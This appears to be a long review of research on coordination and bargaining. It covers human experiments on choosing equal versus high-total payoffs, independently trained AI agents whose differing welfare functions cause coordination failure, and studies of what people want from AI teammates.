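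Faillo and colleagues varied the payoffs more systematically. In their experiment, 126 students at the University of Trento each played 18 games for euros and learned the results only at the end. The screen showed three circles, each with an amount for "you" and an amount for "the other". Partners received those amounts if they clicked the same circle, and nothing otherwise. Two of the circles were always identical or mirror images of each other, so players had no reliable way to choose between them. The third was different from both. The table covers eight of the games, with matching rates calculated across all 63 pairs.

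| Game | Two similar options | Odd option | Total: similar, odd | Chose the odd option | Pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G3 | 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 20, 18 | 13.5% | 48% |
| G4 | 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 19, 16 | 43.7% | 33% |
| G7 | 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 19, 18 | 69.0% | 52% |
| G8 | 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 20, 20 | 17.5% | 43% |
| G9 | 12, 9 and 9, 12 | 11, 10 | 21, 21 | 69.0% | 59% |
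| G10 | 11, 10 and 10, 11 | 12, 9 | 21, 21 | 19.8% | 40% |
| G11 | 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 88.9% | 81% |
| G12 | 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 11, 10 | 20, 21 | 49.2% | 37% |

G8 to G11 give the clearest evidence, because all three options in each game have the same total. Partners who only wanted the highest total should have chosen the odd option in all four games, since it was the only one they could be sure to match on. Most students did so in G9 and G11, where it was more equal than the alternatives, but fewer than one in five did in G8 and G10, where it was less equal. In G8, partners who both took the odd option would have received 11 and 9, but most students aimed for 10 each, and fewer than half of the pairs matched.

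In G12, two options paid both players 10 euros, and the third paid one player 11 and the other 10. The third option had the highest total and was the only sure way to match, but about half of the students chose one of the equal splits. Self-interest had little to do with the choice, since 30 of the 63 students who stood to get 11 from the unequal option chose it, as did 32 of the 63 who stood to get 10. Only 37 per cent of pairs matched, barely more than the one third expected if everyone had chosen at random. When Faillo and colleagues offered 10 each against 10 and 9 or 9 and 10, total, equality and uniqueness all favoured 10 each; 97.6 per cent of students chose it and 95 per cent of pairs matched.

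### Individual motives and rival accounts of the goal

Level-k reasoning and team reasoning did about equally well across the 18 games. Faillo and colleagues' version of team reasoning allows for the risk of a mismatch, so it always predicts the odd option. Level-k correctly predicted whether students would choose that option more or less often than chance in twelve games, and team reasoning did so in eleven, though this is a lenient test. Both failed in G8 and G10. Level-k works in games like G3, where the odd option pays both players less. It fails badly in G11, where it predicts that players at level 1 and above will try for the payoff of 11 or respond to someone who does, and that only random choosers will pick the equal split. In fact, 88.9 per cent of students picked the equal split.

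Adding inequity aversion to level-k reasoning helps explain the choices in G11, but only if a player would give up more than half a euro to avoid being one euro ahead. In G7, the player would have to be willing to give up more than a whole euro, and so would rather throw money away than be ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed this model of inequity aversion, considered that very implausible. The students seem to have been looking for an option that both partners could settle on, and equality helped them find one.

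Equality can fit into team reasoning in two ways. Faillo and colleagues suggest that it affects whether people reason as a team, because people can more easily see themselves as playing a part in a joint plan if everyone benefits equally. Karpus and Gold suggest that equality matters because of the team's goal. In their account, people first find the outcomes with the greatest mutual advantage and then use uniqueness to choose among them. By their count, this explains the results of ten of the eleven games in a pilot version of the experiment.

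The later experiment is less favourable to their account. In G4, 43.7 per cent chose the option paying 8 each, although both players would have gained more from either of the other options. Players seeking mutual advantage would not have chosen it. The results of G10 fit poorly with the version of the measure that divides by each player's largest possible gain. On that version, the smaller of the two players' advantages is 10/11 for the option paying 11 and 10, 5/6 for its mirror image and 9/11 for the odd option. Players who used this measure would all have chosen the first, but the students who avoided the odd option split 52 to 49 between the other two.

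Comparing each option's smaller payoff in euros fits G10 better, because the two similar options then tie at 10 and the odd one gives 9. Multiplying the payoffs also fits better, giving 110, 110 and 108. Bacharach's suggestion about fairness is close to the multiplication rule. Gold notes that he offered it as a testable hypothesis about people who know only the payoffs, and that his example was John Nash's bargaining theory, whose solution maximises the product of the players' gains. The smaller-payoff and multiplication rules both pick the more popular side in all four games where the totals are equal, so these games do not distinguish between them.

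People also do not seem to fall into fixed types. The share choosing the odd option ranged from 1.6 per cent in one game to 97.6 per cent in another, so most students must have changed their approach from game to game. Faillo and colleagues found some differences between individuals, but only a hint that under 10 per cent might always reason as a team.

### When people can decline to take part

Participants in these experiments had to play, whereas people in a market can walk away, which may change what they think they owe each other. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2022), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, study a norm for voluntary interactions. The norm is that if people share expectations about how an interaction normally goes, anyone who enters it voluntarily should meet those expectations for as long as the others do. For example, where courteous taxi drivers normally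 get a tip, passengers who choose to ride with a courteous driver should tip, whether or not they believe that tipping raises the pair's total payoff or makes their payoffs more equal.

Someone who maximizes summed payoff would enter an exchange at a personal loss if they expected the other party to gain more than they lost, but people who follow the Principle of Mutual Benefit enter only if they expect to gain. After entering, they may play honestly even when cheating would earn them more, and some who could profit only by cheating don't enter.

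Isoni and colleagues examined this in a laboratory market where traders could not fully enforce their contracts. They found strong evidence that behaviour before and after entry differed as expected. Their model also predicts that material incentives can make people more trustworthy, but they found no such effect in the experiment. They kept refining the model after running the experiment, and describe the results as relevant evidence rather than a direct test.

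### What an agent may assume about an unfamiliar person

An agent should not assume that a person wants the highest total, though that assumption is fairly safe when the option with the highest total also pays everyone equally and stands out. If the totals are the same or nearly so, the more equal option is the better guess, even when it makes matching harder. But when the equal option pays both partners less, as in G4, or the unequal option pays neither of them less, as in G12, the experiments don't support a reliable guess, and the agent would do better to ask.

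An obvious label may not help people coordinate either when they prefer different outcomes. Crawford and colleagues found that Chicago students matched easily on the Sears Tower when matching on either of two buildings paid the same, but did no better than chance once each player slightly preferred a different building. Andrea Isoni and colleagues reported in 2013 that people matched more often than chance in a bargaining version of this problem, though conflicting interests still made matching harder.

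These figures come mostly from students who played with anonymous strangers for a few euros or dollars, so they are weak evidence about colleagues on a real project. If the person is free to refuse, the agent should also expect them to turn down a plan that leaves them worse off, however much the team gains. Once the person has agreed, the agent should assume they expect the usual terms.

Watching a person's choices helps the agent identify their goal only if different goals would lead to different choices. A person who chooses the equal split in G11 could be adding the payoffs, multiplying them or comparing the smaller ones, because someone who adds them might choose it to be sure of a match. The agent would learn more from the same person's choice in G8, since anyone who adds payoffs and allows for the risk of a mismatch should accept 11 and 9.

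## Independently trained agents with different welfare functions

A person who misjudges a stranger's idea of the team's goal can often adjust. A software agent may be less able to, because its developers may have fixed its team goal during training. In a paper for two workshops at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two agents have different team goals fixed during training.

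In this setting, several principals each train an agent and then deploy it among agents that other principals have trained. For example, two companies might separately train systems to negotiate for them. Training gives each agent a policy, a rule that determines its action for every history of observations. Each policy therefore includes some trade-off between the two companies' interests, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

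*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, working draft, March 2021) compares independently trained agents with different welfare functions to the house buyer in an example by the economist Thomas Schelling. The buyer's board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller is already committed to $19,000, the sale may fail.

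Separate training is less of a problem in purely competitive two-player games because, as Hammond and colleagues explain, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies carry no such guarantee in games with shared interests. In the concert game, a row player who always chooses Bach earns 4 with a partner who does the same and nothing with a partner who always chooses Stravinsky.

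In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) had proposed that principals deploy agents that maximise a welfare function and punish a partner who deviates. That works if the principals use the same function. The 2021 paper examined what happens when their functions differ, and it is the starting point for research on this mismatch.

### Why symmetry helps

Stastny and colleagues define a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where players who aim for different ones reach none of them. They illustrate three types with the payoffs below. In each game, players who choose different concerts get nothing.

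| Type of game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In pure coordination games, the players have identical interests, so they have no reason to disagree about welfare functions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about all games in which the agents share a single reward, where maximising welfare is the same as maximising that reward.

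In a bargaining problem, the players prefer different equilibria. The problem is symmetric if, whenever the players can get payoffs (a, b), they can also get (b, a). Players in the symmetric concert game can toss a coin that both can see, and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They each get 2.5 on average, and neither can gain by ignoring the coin while the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

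Stastny and colleagues say that all impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. The claim is slightly too strong, because a partner who adds the payoffs gets 5 for the coin and for either concert, and so is indifferent between them. The players also need a shared signal. Without one, the symmetric equilibrium is for each player to choose their own favourite with probability 3/5. Each then averages 1.2, less than the 2 they would get if they went together to the concert they like less.

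In asymmetric problems, impartiality still rules out some outcomes. Suppose the players must choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial welfare function gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), and (11, 1) is worse for both players than (15, 10). So an impartial function that respects Pareto efficiency cannot rank (1, 11) above (15, 10).

The asymmetric concert game has no such easy answer. The table shows how three welfare functions score its two concerts and a fair coin toss between them.

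| Plan | Average payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared fair coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

As before, maximizing the sum selects Bach and maximizing the smaller payoff selects Stravinsky, but maximizing the product selects the coin. If the players choose Bach with probability q, the product of their average payoffs is (2 + 2q)(2 − q), which is highest when q is one half. Stastny and colleagues say there is normative disagreement when principals have independently trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions like these. They argue that each function is based on a reasonable principle, so the principals need not be selfish or confused to disagree.

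They did not test Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage, which scores each of the two concerts at 1/2 and the coin flip at 3/4. A pair that pursues mutual advantage can therefore choose the coin flip if it can use a shared signal.

The measure favours an even split because doubling the column player's payoffs, which leaves that player's preferences unchanged, turns the game into a symmetric bargaining problem. The payoffs become 4 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 4 for Stravinsky. The disagreement in this game therefore depends on treating a point of one player's reward as comparable with a point of the other's. Rescaling cannot make the earlier game symmetric, where the payoffs were 6 and 1 for Bach and 3 and 3 for Stravinsky.

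Stastny and colleagues note that normative disagreement comes in degrees, and as an example of a measure they give the difference between the highest possible sum of payoffs and the highest possible value of the smaller payoff. This is a poor measure, because the difference is 1 even in the pure coordination game, where there is nothing to disagree about. Scoring one rule's choice by the other rule's standard is more informative. In the asymmetric game, a partner who adds payoffs scores going to Stravinsky at 4 out of a possible 5, while a partner who looks at the smaller payoff scores going to Bach at 1 out of a possible 2.

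### Four rules for sharing the gains

Economists have studied welfare functions like these as solutions to bargaining problems. The solutions usually start from the disagreement payoff, which each player gets if bargaining fails. A player's gain is the amount by which an outcome exceeds it. In the concert game the disagreement payoffs are 0. The 2021 paper lists four rules:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs.
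- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, among Pareto-optimal outcomes.
- The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the Pareto-optimal outcome in which the players' gains are in the same ratio as their largest possible gains.

The largest possible gains in the asymmetric concert game are 4 for the row player and 2 for the column player, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires the row player to gain twice as much. The fair coin meets this requirement, with gains of 3 and 1.5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules therefore give the same result here, as does mutual advantage, which also compares gains with the largest possible ones.

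An axiom is a property that a good rule should have. The table follows Stastny and colleagues' summary, but they list no exceptions in the last row.

| Axiom | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaling a player's payoffs makes no difference | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
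| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes, with exceptions |

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defends the rescaling axiom with the familiar argument that rescaling a player's payoffs leaves their preferences unchanged. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules violate the axiom because they compare the players' payoffs directly.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a choice between two outcomes should not depend on whether some other outcome is available. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom and the three above it in the table. The result assumes that players can use lotteries, such as the coin toss.

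The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule breaks the independence axiom because it depends on each player's best possible payoff. Steinerberger (2026) gives an example in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*. Either of two players can get 1 while the other gets nothing, or player 1 can get 1/2 while player 2 gets 1, and lotteries over these outcomes are also allowed. The Nash rule gives player 1 1/2 and player 2 1, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them 2/3 each. If we remove every outcome that pays player 1 more than 2/3, both solutions are still available, and the Nash solution stays the same. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives player 1 only 4/7 and player 2 6/7, because player 1's best possible payoff has fallen to 2/3.

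Resource monotonicity requires that no player lose when the available payoffs improve. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes a case in which adding new possibilities changes the Nash solution from 0.7 each to 0.8 and 0.65, so one player loses. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their rule to prevent this.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule prevents a new option from making a player worse off only if the players' best possible payoffs stay the same. Suppose two players can get 1 each, and a new option then pays them 0 and 2. The rule now uses a lottery that gives them 2/3 and 4/3 on average, so the first player is worse off. The egalitarian rule has a similar exception. It selects an agreement that pays 1 and 2 if that is the only one available, but if another pays 1.5 each, it switches and the second player loses half a point.

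Since no rule satisfies every axiom, two principals can choose different rules and each defend their choice. People's preferences don't settle which rule to use either. In their draft, Stastny and colleagues call the experimental evidence on these preferences inconclusive, although Steinerberger cites later work by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

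Steinerberger also calculated how far apart the rules' solutions can be when each player's payoffs run from 0 to 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart, and the example above is the extreme case. The utilitarian solution can be about 0.71 from both. This happens when one outcome gives player 1 everything and player 2 almost nothing, and every other outcome has a slightly lower total. The utilitarian rule selects that outcome, while the other two give each player about half.

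Even rules that nearly agree can lead to complete failure if each agent acts on its own rule. In the example where Nash gives 1/2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and Kalai-Smorodinsky gives 2/3 to each, suppose both players must state a demand and get nothing if the demands are incompatible. If player 1 follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for 2/3, while player 2 follows Nash and asks for 1, they get nothing. If they swap rules, player 1 asks for 1/2 and player 2 asks for 2/3. Both get what they asked for, although player 2 could have had 1.

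### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Stastny and colleagues used four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other agent picks up a coin of the first agent's colour, so the pair does best if each agent collects only its own colour.

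The other two environments are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated asymmetric concert game, and the other is a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Both agents must step onto a cooperation coin at the same time to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the agents always collect cooperation coins, but one agent benefits more from them than the other. A fairer plan lets the other agent sometimes take a disagreement coin.

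The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. One of them, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), modifies ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy to increase its own reward. A LOLA agent also accounts for how its adjustment will affect its partner's next learning step. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, so the researchers classified the trained pairs by the function their payoffs seemed to maximise.

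The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, comes from Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich. It trains a cooperative policy and a punishment policy. During play, the agent compares the rewards from its partner's action with the rewards the cooperative action would have produced. If the partner appears to have defected, the agent punishes it for a while. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative policy maximised the sum of rewards. Stastny and colleagues let the principal choose the welfare function, and made the punishment harsher by training the agent to minimise its partner's reward.

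The researchers trained tit-for-tat agents on two welfare functions, the sum of the agents' rewards and an inequity-averse function. The second subtracts from that sum a penalty for the difference between the agents' accumulated rewards, with recent rewards counting more. In a single round of the concert game, it would give Bach a score of 5 minus three times the penalty rate and Stravinsky a score of 4, so Stravinsky scores higher at any rate above one third. The draft explains that the researchers chose these functions largely because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them, so the experiments do not compare all four bargaining rules.

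In self-play, an agent meets the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it meets an agent from a different training run. To compare environments, the researchers calculated a normalised score:

normalised score = the larger, over the welfare functions w in the experiment, of (w(result) − w(failure)) / (w(best) − w(failure))

Here "failure" is the outcome when cooperation breaks down, and "best" is the highest value of w that any pair could reach. In the concert game, always going to Bach scores 1 because it maximises the sum, and always going to Stravinsky also scores 1 because it maximises the inequity-averse function. Going to different concerts scores 0. This way of scoring doesn't favour one principal's idea of fairness, but one of them can still be unhappy with a result that scores highly.

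In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from different training runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The draft gives the average payoffs per round for tit-for-tat agents in the concert game, based on 40 training runs.

| Welfare functions | Self-play | Cross-play |
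|---|---|---|
| Sum for both | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Inequity-averse for both | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Agents with different welfare functions got nothing, regardless of which player had which function. Agents with the same function did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, so meeting an unfamiliar partner made little difference by itself.

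LOLA agents failed less completely, but they failed without having been assigned different welfare functions. In the concert game, their average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. In self-play, most pairs had settled close to one of three patterns: always Bach, which maximises the sum of payoffs; always Stravinsky, which maximises the inequity-averse function; or alternating between the two, which maximises the Nash product. Different training runs can settle on different patterns, so two principals could run the same code and still deploy incompatible agents.

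In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, tit-for-tat agents in cross-play scored 0.82 when both used the sum as their welfare function and 0.95 when both used the inequity-averse function. Pairs with different functions scored 0.12 with the functions assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The average for these mixed pairs was 0.52, but the drop came almost entirely from one of the two assignments.

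Stastny and colleagues don't explain this gap, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. Suppose the agent that gains less from cooperation coins is inequity-averse and takes a disagreement coin, while its partner maximizes the sum of their payoffs. The partner expects both agents to collect only cooperation coins, so it treats this as a violation. If the welfare functions are swapped, the agent that gains less never takes a disagreement coin as compensation, though its partner would have allowed it. Different welfare functions therefore cause a clash only when each agent's function favours that agent.

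### Stubbornness and mistaken punishment

The two bargaining environments exposed different weaknesses in the tit-for-tat agents. In the concert game, they did not treat a partner with a different welfare function as a defector. An agent gains nothing by going to the wrong concert, so there is nothing to punish. But the agents had no way to react to the disagreement, so one kept choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky, although either would have earned something by switching.

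In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, agents mistook some of their partner's attempts to follow an impartial welfare function for defection and punished them. Agents punish by waiting, which prevents the pair from collecting cooperation coins, so a partner that was trying to make the rewards fairer would lose rewards. This is a version of the problem in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, where the column player could not tell from the row player's choice whether it was meant to exploit the team or serve it.

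Stricter punishment can make the breakdown permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two agents can each have a policy that is optimal by its own welfare function and still punish each other for the rest of a repeated game. Their proof uses agents that punish forever after the first deviation. In the concert game, the row player would punish by always choosing Bach, which limits the column player to at most 1. The column player would punish by always choosing Stravinsky, which limits the row player to at most 2. Both would get nothing, and they would behave exactly like stubborn agents that never noticed a deviation.

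When two agents follow rival equilibrium plans, each can get at most what it would have earned by adopting its partner's plan, because no response to an equilibrium plan does better than following it too. In the concert game, these limits are 2 for a row player that uses the sum of payoffs and 1 for a column player that is inequity-averse. The tit-for-tat agents each got 0, so they lost more than the conflict between their welfare functions required. Stastny and colleagues also tested agents that could switch between welfare functions. These failed less often, but a partner that refused to switch could exploit them.

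### Later evidence and rival explanations

Studies from 2024 to 2026 help to show how widely the result might apply, although not all of them examined agents trained on different welfare functions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety scenarios as six types of two-player game, compares three welfare functions: the sum of the payoffs, the smaller payoff, and the product of the players' gains above their lowest payoffs. The same outcomes were best under all three functions in 90 per cent of scenarios. The functions differed only in Chicken, where mutual cooperation often had the same total payoff as an outcome in which one player gives way. Many interactions may therefore never reveal that two agents have different welfare functions. However, the 90 per cent figure depends on which games the researchers chose, so it does not indicate how often commercial agents would disagree.

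A game can contain conflicting interests without testing normative disagreement. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, includes a grid game in which a red and a blue player both earn points by meeting on a block of either colour. The player whose colour matches the block gets 2 points and the other gets 1. Because the game is symmetric, taking turns is an obvious fair solution. A model may fail to coordinate here because it is stubborn or unskilled, even if it agrees with its partner about what is fair.

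Stubborn self-interest can also produce the same result as mismatched welfare functions. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two agents played a one-off version of the concert problem, and each chose the best response to what it expected from the other. Each stuck to its preferred equilibrium, and both got nothing. Learning agents paired with one of these agents adapted and gave way. A payoff of zero alone therefore does not show that two agents had different team goals. An investigator would also need to know their training objectives or see how they behave in other games.

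*The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) offers a rival explanation for such failures. It argues that many algorithms for mixed-interest games approximate a Stackelberg strategy, in which a player commits first and expects the other to respond as well as possible. If both players in the concert game expect to lead, the row player chooses Bach and the column player chooses Stravinsky, so they miscoordinate even though neither is following a principle of fairness. This could explain some failures between agents whose designers never specified a welfare function. It explains the tit-for-tat results less well, since those agents coordinated when they had the same welfare function and failed when they had different ones.

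Better reasoning may not settle which equilibrium to choose either. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers repeated games, including one in which the players can keep choosing the same joint outcome or alternate between two. Its proposed method should lead agents to a particular cooperative equilibrium once something has made it easier to select one. But agents with different welfare functions disagree about which equilibrium to select.

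*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) addresses the selection problem with an external device that gives both agents the joint plan to follow. It compares the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules for choosing the plan. Such a device prevents the agents from following parts of different plans, but someone still has to choose the rule, and principals who disagree about fairness may disagree about that choice.

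Researchers also need a way to judge success without favoring one agent's welfare function. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) calls two agents compatible if, with high probability, at least one Pareto-optimal equilibrium is not clearly better for both of them than what they achieved. In the concert game, a pair that earned LOLA's average cross-play payoffs, 1.30 and 0.70, would fail this test because both agents would earn more at either concert. A pair with the self-play averages, 2.69 and 1.34, would pass because the row player would earn less at the Stravinsky concert. The test needs no welfare function, but it is lenient, since both agents in the second pair would have earned more on average by letting a fair coin choose the concert.

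### How far the 2021 results reach

The experiments are strong evidence that different welfare functions can cause complete failure, because the researchers varied the functions while keeping the game and the algorithm the same. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in practice, because every environment had only two players, and the agents were small by current standards and could not negotiate before or during play. Language models can at least state their goals, though they may have fairness preferences of their own.

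Some of the researchers' choices probably made the agents look more reliable than they would be in deployment. In the concert game, some agents trained on the sum learned to go to Stravinsky together, and the researchers discarded those policies. A principal who did not check for this could deploy such an agent, which could then clash with a partner trained on the same function. The researchers also chose the training settings that gave the best results in self-play.

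The LOLA result from the bargaining version of the Coin Game deserves less weight. Most of the agents learned policies close to the egalitarian outcome, so the researchers labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". Pairs with different labels did only slightly worse than pairs with the same label, as expected when the policies were so similar.

Stastny and colleagues also assumed that each agent had a correct model of the environment and knew its partner's rewards. Real principals may train their agents in different simulators and may have reasons to misreport what they want. For example, a company could gain by understating its own payoffs if it expects its partner's agent to maximise the smaller payoff. In either case, even two agents with the same welfare function could calculate different best plans.

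## What human teammates want besides a high score

Stastny and colleagues could compare agents with different welfare functions because they chose the functions themselves, but nobody chooses a person's goals this way. Developers usually train a collaborative agent to maximise a task score, such as the number of soups a pair delivers in a cooking game, and assume the person wants the same thing. The person may also want control, a preferred role, a partner whose moves make sense, less effort, a chance to learn or a good time.

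### Score plus personal terms

One can write the person's objective as the score plus a weighted sum of other things:

person's objective = S + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here S is the task score, which is the agent's only objective. Each x measures something the person cares about besides the score, such as how many decisions they get to make, and its weight w is the number of points they would give up for one more unit of x.

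*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces its training method with the following situation, though the numbers here are made up. A person and an agent share a pot that makes soup from onions or tomatoes, and a mixture is worthless. The onions are closer, so the pair can earn 10 points from onion soup but only 7 from tomato soup. The person likes cooking with tomatoes, and doing so is worth 12 points to them whatever the agent does.

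| Person adds | Agent adds | Score | Person's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | Onions | 10 | 10 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 7 | 19 |
| Tomatoes | Onions | 0 | 12 |
| Onions | Tomatoes | 0 | 0 |

An agent that assumes the person only wants points adds onions and expects a score of 10. But the person would rather spoil the soup, which is worth 12 to them, than help make onion soup, which is worth 10, so they add tomatoes and the pair scores nothing. This is miscoordination, because making tomato soup together would have scored 7 points and the person would have preferred it too. An agent that knew the person would add tomatoes could get those 7 points by adding them as well, even if it didn't care whether the person enjoyed cooking.

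If cooking with tomatoes were worth 5 points instead of 12, the person would still prefer tomato soup, but would switch to onions if they were sure the agent would never give way. The pair would then face the same problem as the two concertgoers. If cooking with tomatoes were worth less than 3 points, the person would prefer onion soup too.

A personal term can also leave the person dissatisfied without any miscoordination. Suppose an agent can collect 8 points and leave 2 for the person, or collect 5 and leave 4. It chooses the first plan because the total is 10 instead of 9. If the person gives double weight to the points they collect themselves, they rate the plans at 12 and 13 and prefer the second. Switching would lower the team's score, so neither plan is better by both standards. Only the person is worse off because of the mismatch, like the column player in the altered Prisoner's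 Dilemma.

### Contribution and control

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found a case much like this in an experiment. A person and one of five AI agents collected points by intercepting targets that moved across a screen, with the stated aim of getting the highest possible team score. One agent, called Ignorant, played as if the person were not there. The other four followed rules meant to make them more considerate, such as leaving alone a target the person was already chasing, or going for targets the person was unlikely to pursue. Each participant played one round with each of two agents and then chose between them.

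Teams with the Ignorant agent had the highest average score when at most five targets were on the screen at once. Yet participants chose this agent in only 20 per cent of its pairings, compared with 67 per cent for the most popular agent. With up to 15 targets, they chose the Ignorant agent 23 per cent of the time, and its teams no longer scored highest, though the shortfall was not statistically significant.

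Mayer and colleagues found that the gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted these choices, while neither score alone had a noteworthy effect. People preferred agents that kept the two scores close, and they minded a gap more when the agent was ahead. The students in Faillo and colleagues' experiment also favoured equality, but they were dividing real money. Mayer's participants were asked only to get a high team score, and they still cared who earned the points.

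When few targets were on the screen, participants also disliked agents that took targets a participant was already chasing. The researchers counted these "steals", and the Ignorant agent had the most. The count directly measures interference with the human partner, but not miscoordination, because the team with the most steals also had the highest score.

Another way to handle a preferred role is to let the person assign it. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained agents for Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They added three personal terms to the agent's reward, one each for delivering a dish, putting an onion in the pot and plating a soup. The weights on these terms changed at random between training games, and the agent could see them, so it learned a different way of playing for each combination. A player could then set each weight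 to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

In an experiment with 59 people who could not see these controls, the method produced better partners than ordinary self-play. In a second experiment, participants found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could set the controls. The higher ratings don't prove that people value control for its own sake, because a player who tells the agent to leave the onions alone also gets a more predictable partner and fewer collisions.

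### Delegating work to AI agents

People want similar things from software that does everyday tasks for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work but leaves important decisions to the person. One participant wanted an agent to coordinate appointments but ask for approval before confirming them.

The study distinguishes how much of a task the AI performs, how involved the person remains and how much the AI directs the activity. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting to collaborate was not associated with wanting more or less automation. Asking the AI to do most of the work is therefore poor evidence that a person has handed over the decisions.

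In a hypothetical case, a student asks an agent to improve an essay. The agent aims for the best possible grade and replaces the central argument. The student wanted to keep that argument and puts some of the old paragraphs back, so the essay now argues for two different conclusions and is worse than either the original or the agent's version. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports stated preferences, so it shows that such a mismatch could arise but not how often it makes the work worse.

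Records of real conversations can help show what human teammates want, but they need careful reading. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations and uses a scale of human control that runs from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. A task the AI handled alone gets the same rating whether the person welcomed the help or wanted a larger role.

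In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a person and a language-model agent share control as they navigate a maze. The paper examines whether the agent involves the person more when the person has an advantage at the task. Doing so would be good teamwork, but an agent that only maximizes the score would also hand over control when the person is better at the task, whether or not the person wants it.

*CollabBench* (2026) criticises evaluations of language-model agents in games for often measuring only efficiency, such as the final score, and overlooking emotional and social qualities. It uses language models to simulate players with different personalities, which makes it possible to test many kinds of partner. However, only people can confirm that the simulated players' preferences match their own.

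### Understandable and well-meaning partners

Researchers have studied the wish for an understandable partner mainly with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must play cards in the right order using a limited supply of hints. The highest possible score is 25.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 241 people each played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight. The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated the teamwork. The correlation was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 after excluding an agent that moved at random. At 0.20, the score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score.

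*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while Other-Play had learned the game through reinforcement learning designed for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Each of 29 participants played three games with each agent. The scores did not differ significantly, but participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions and were divided on the eighth, about which agent demanded more mental effort.

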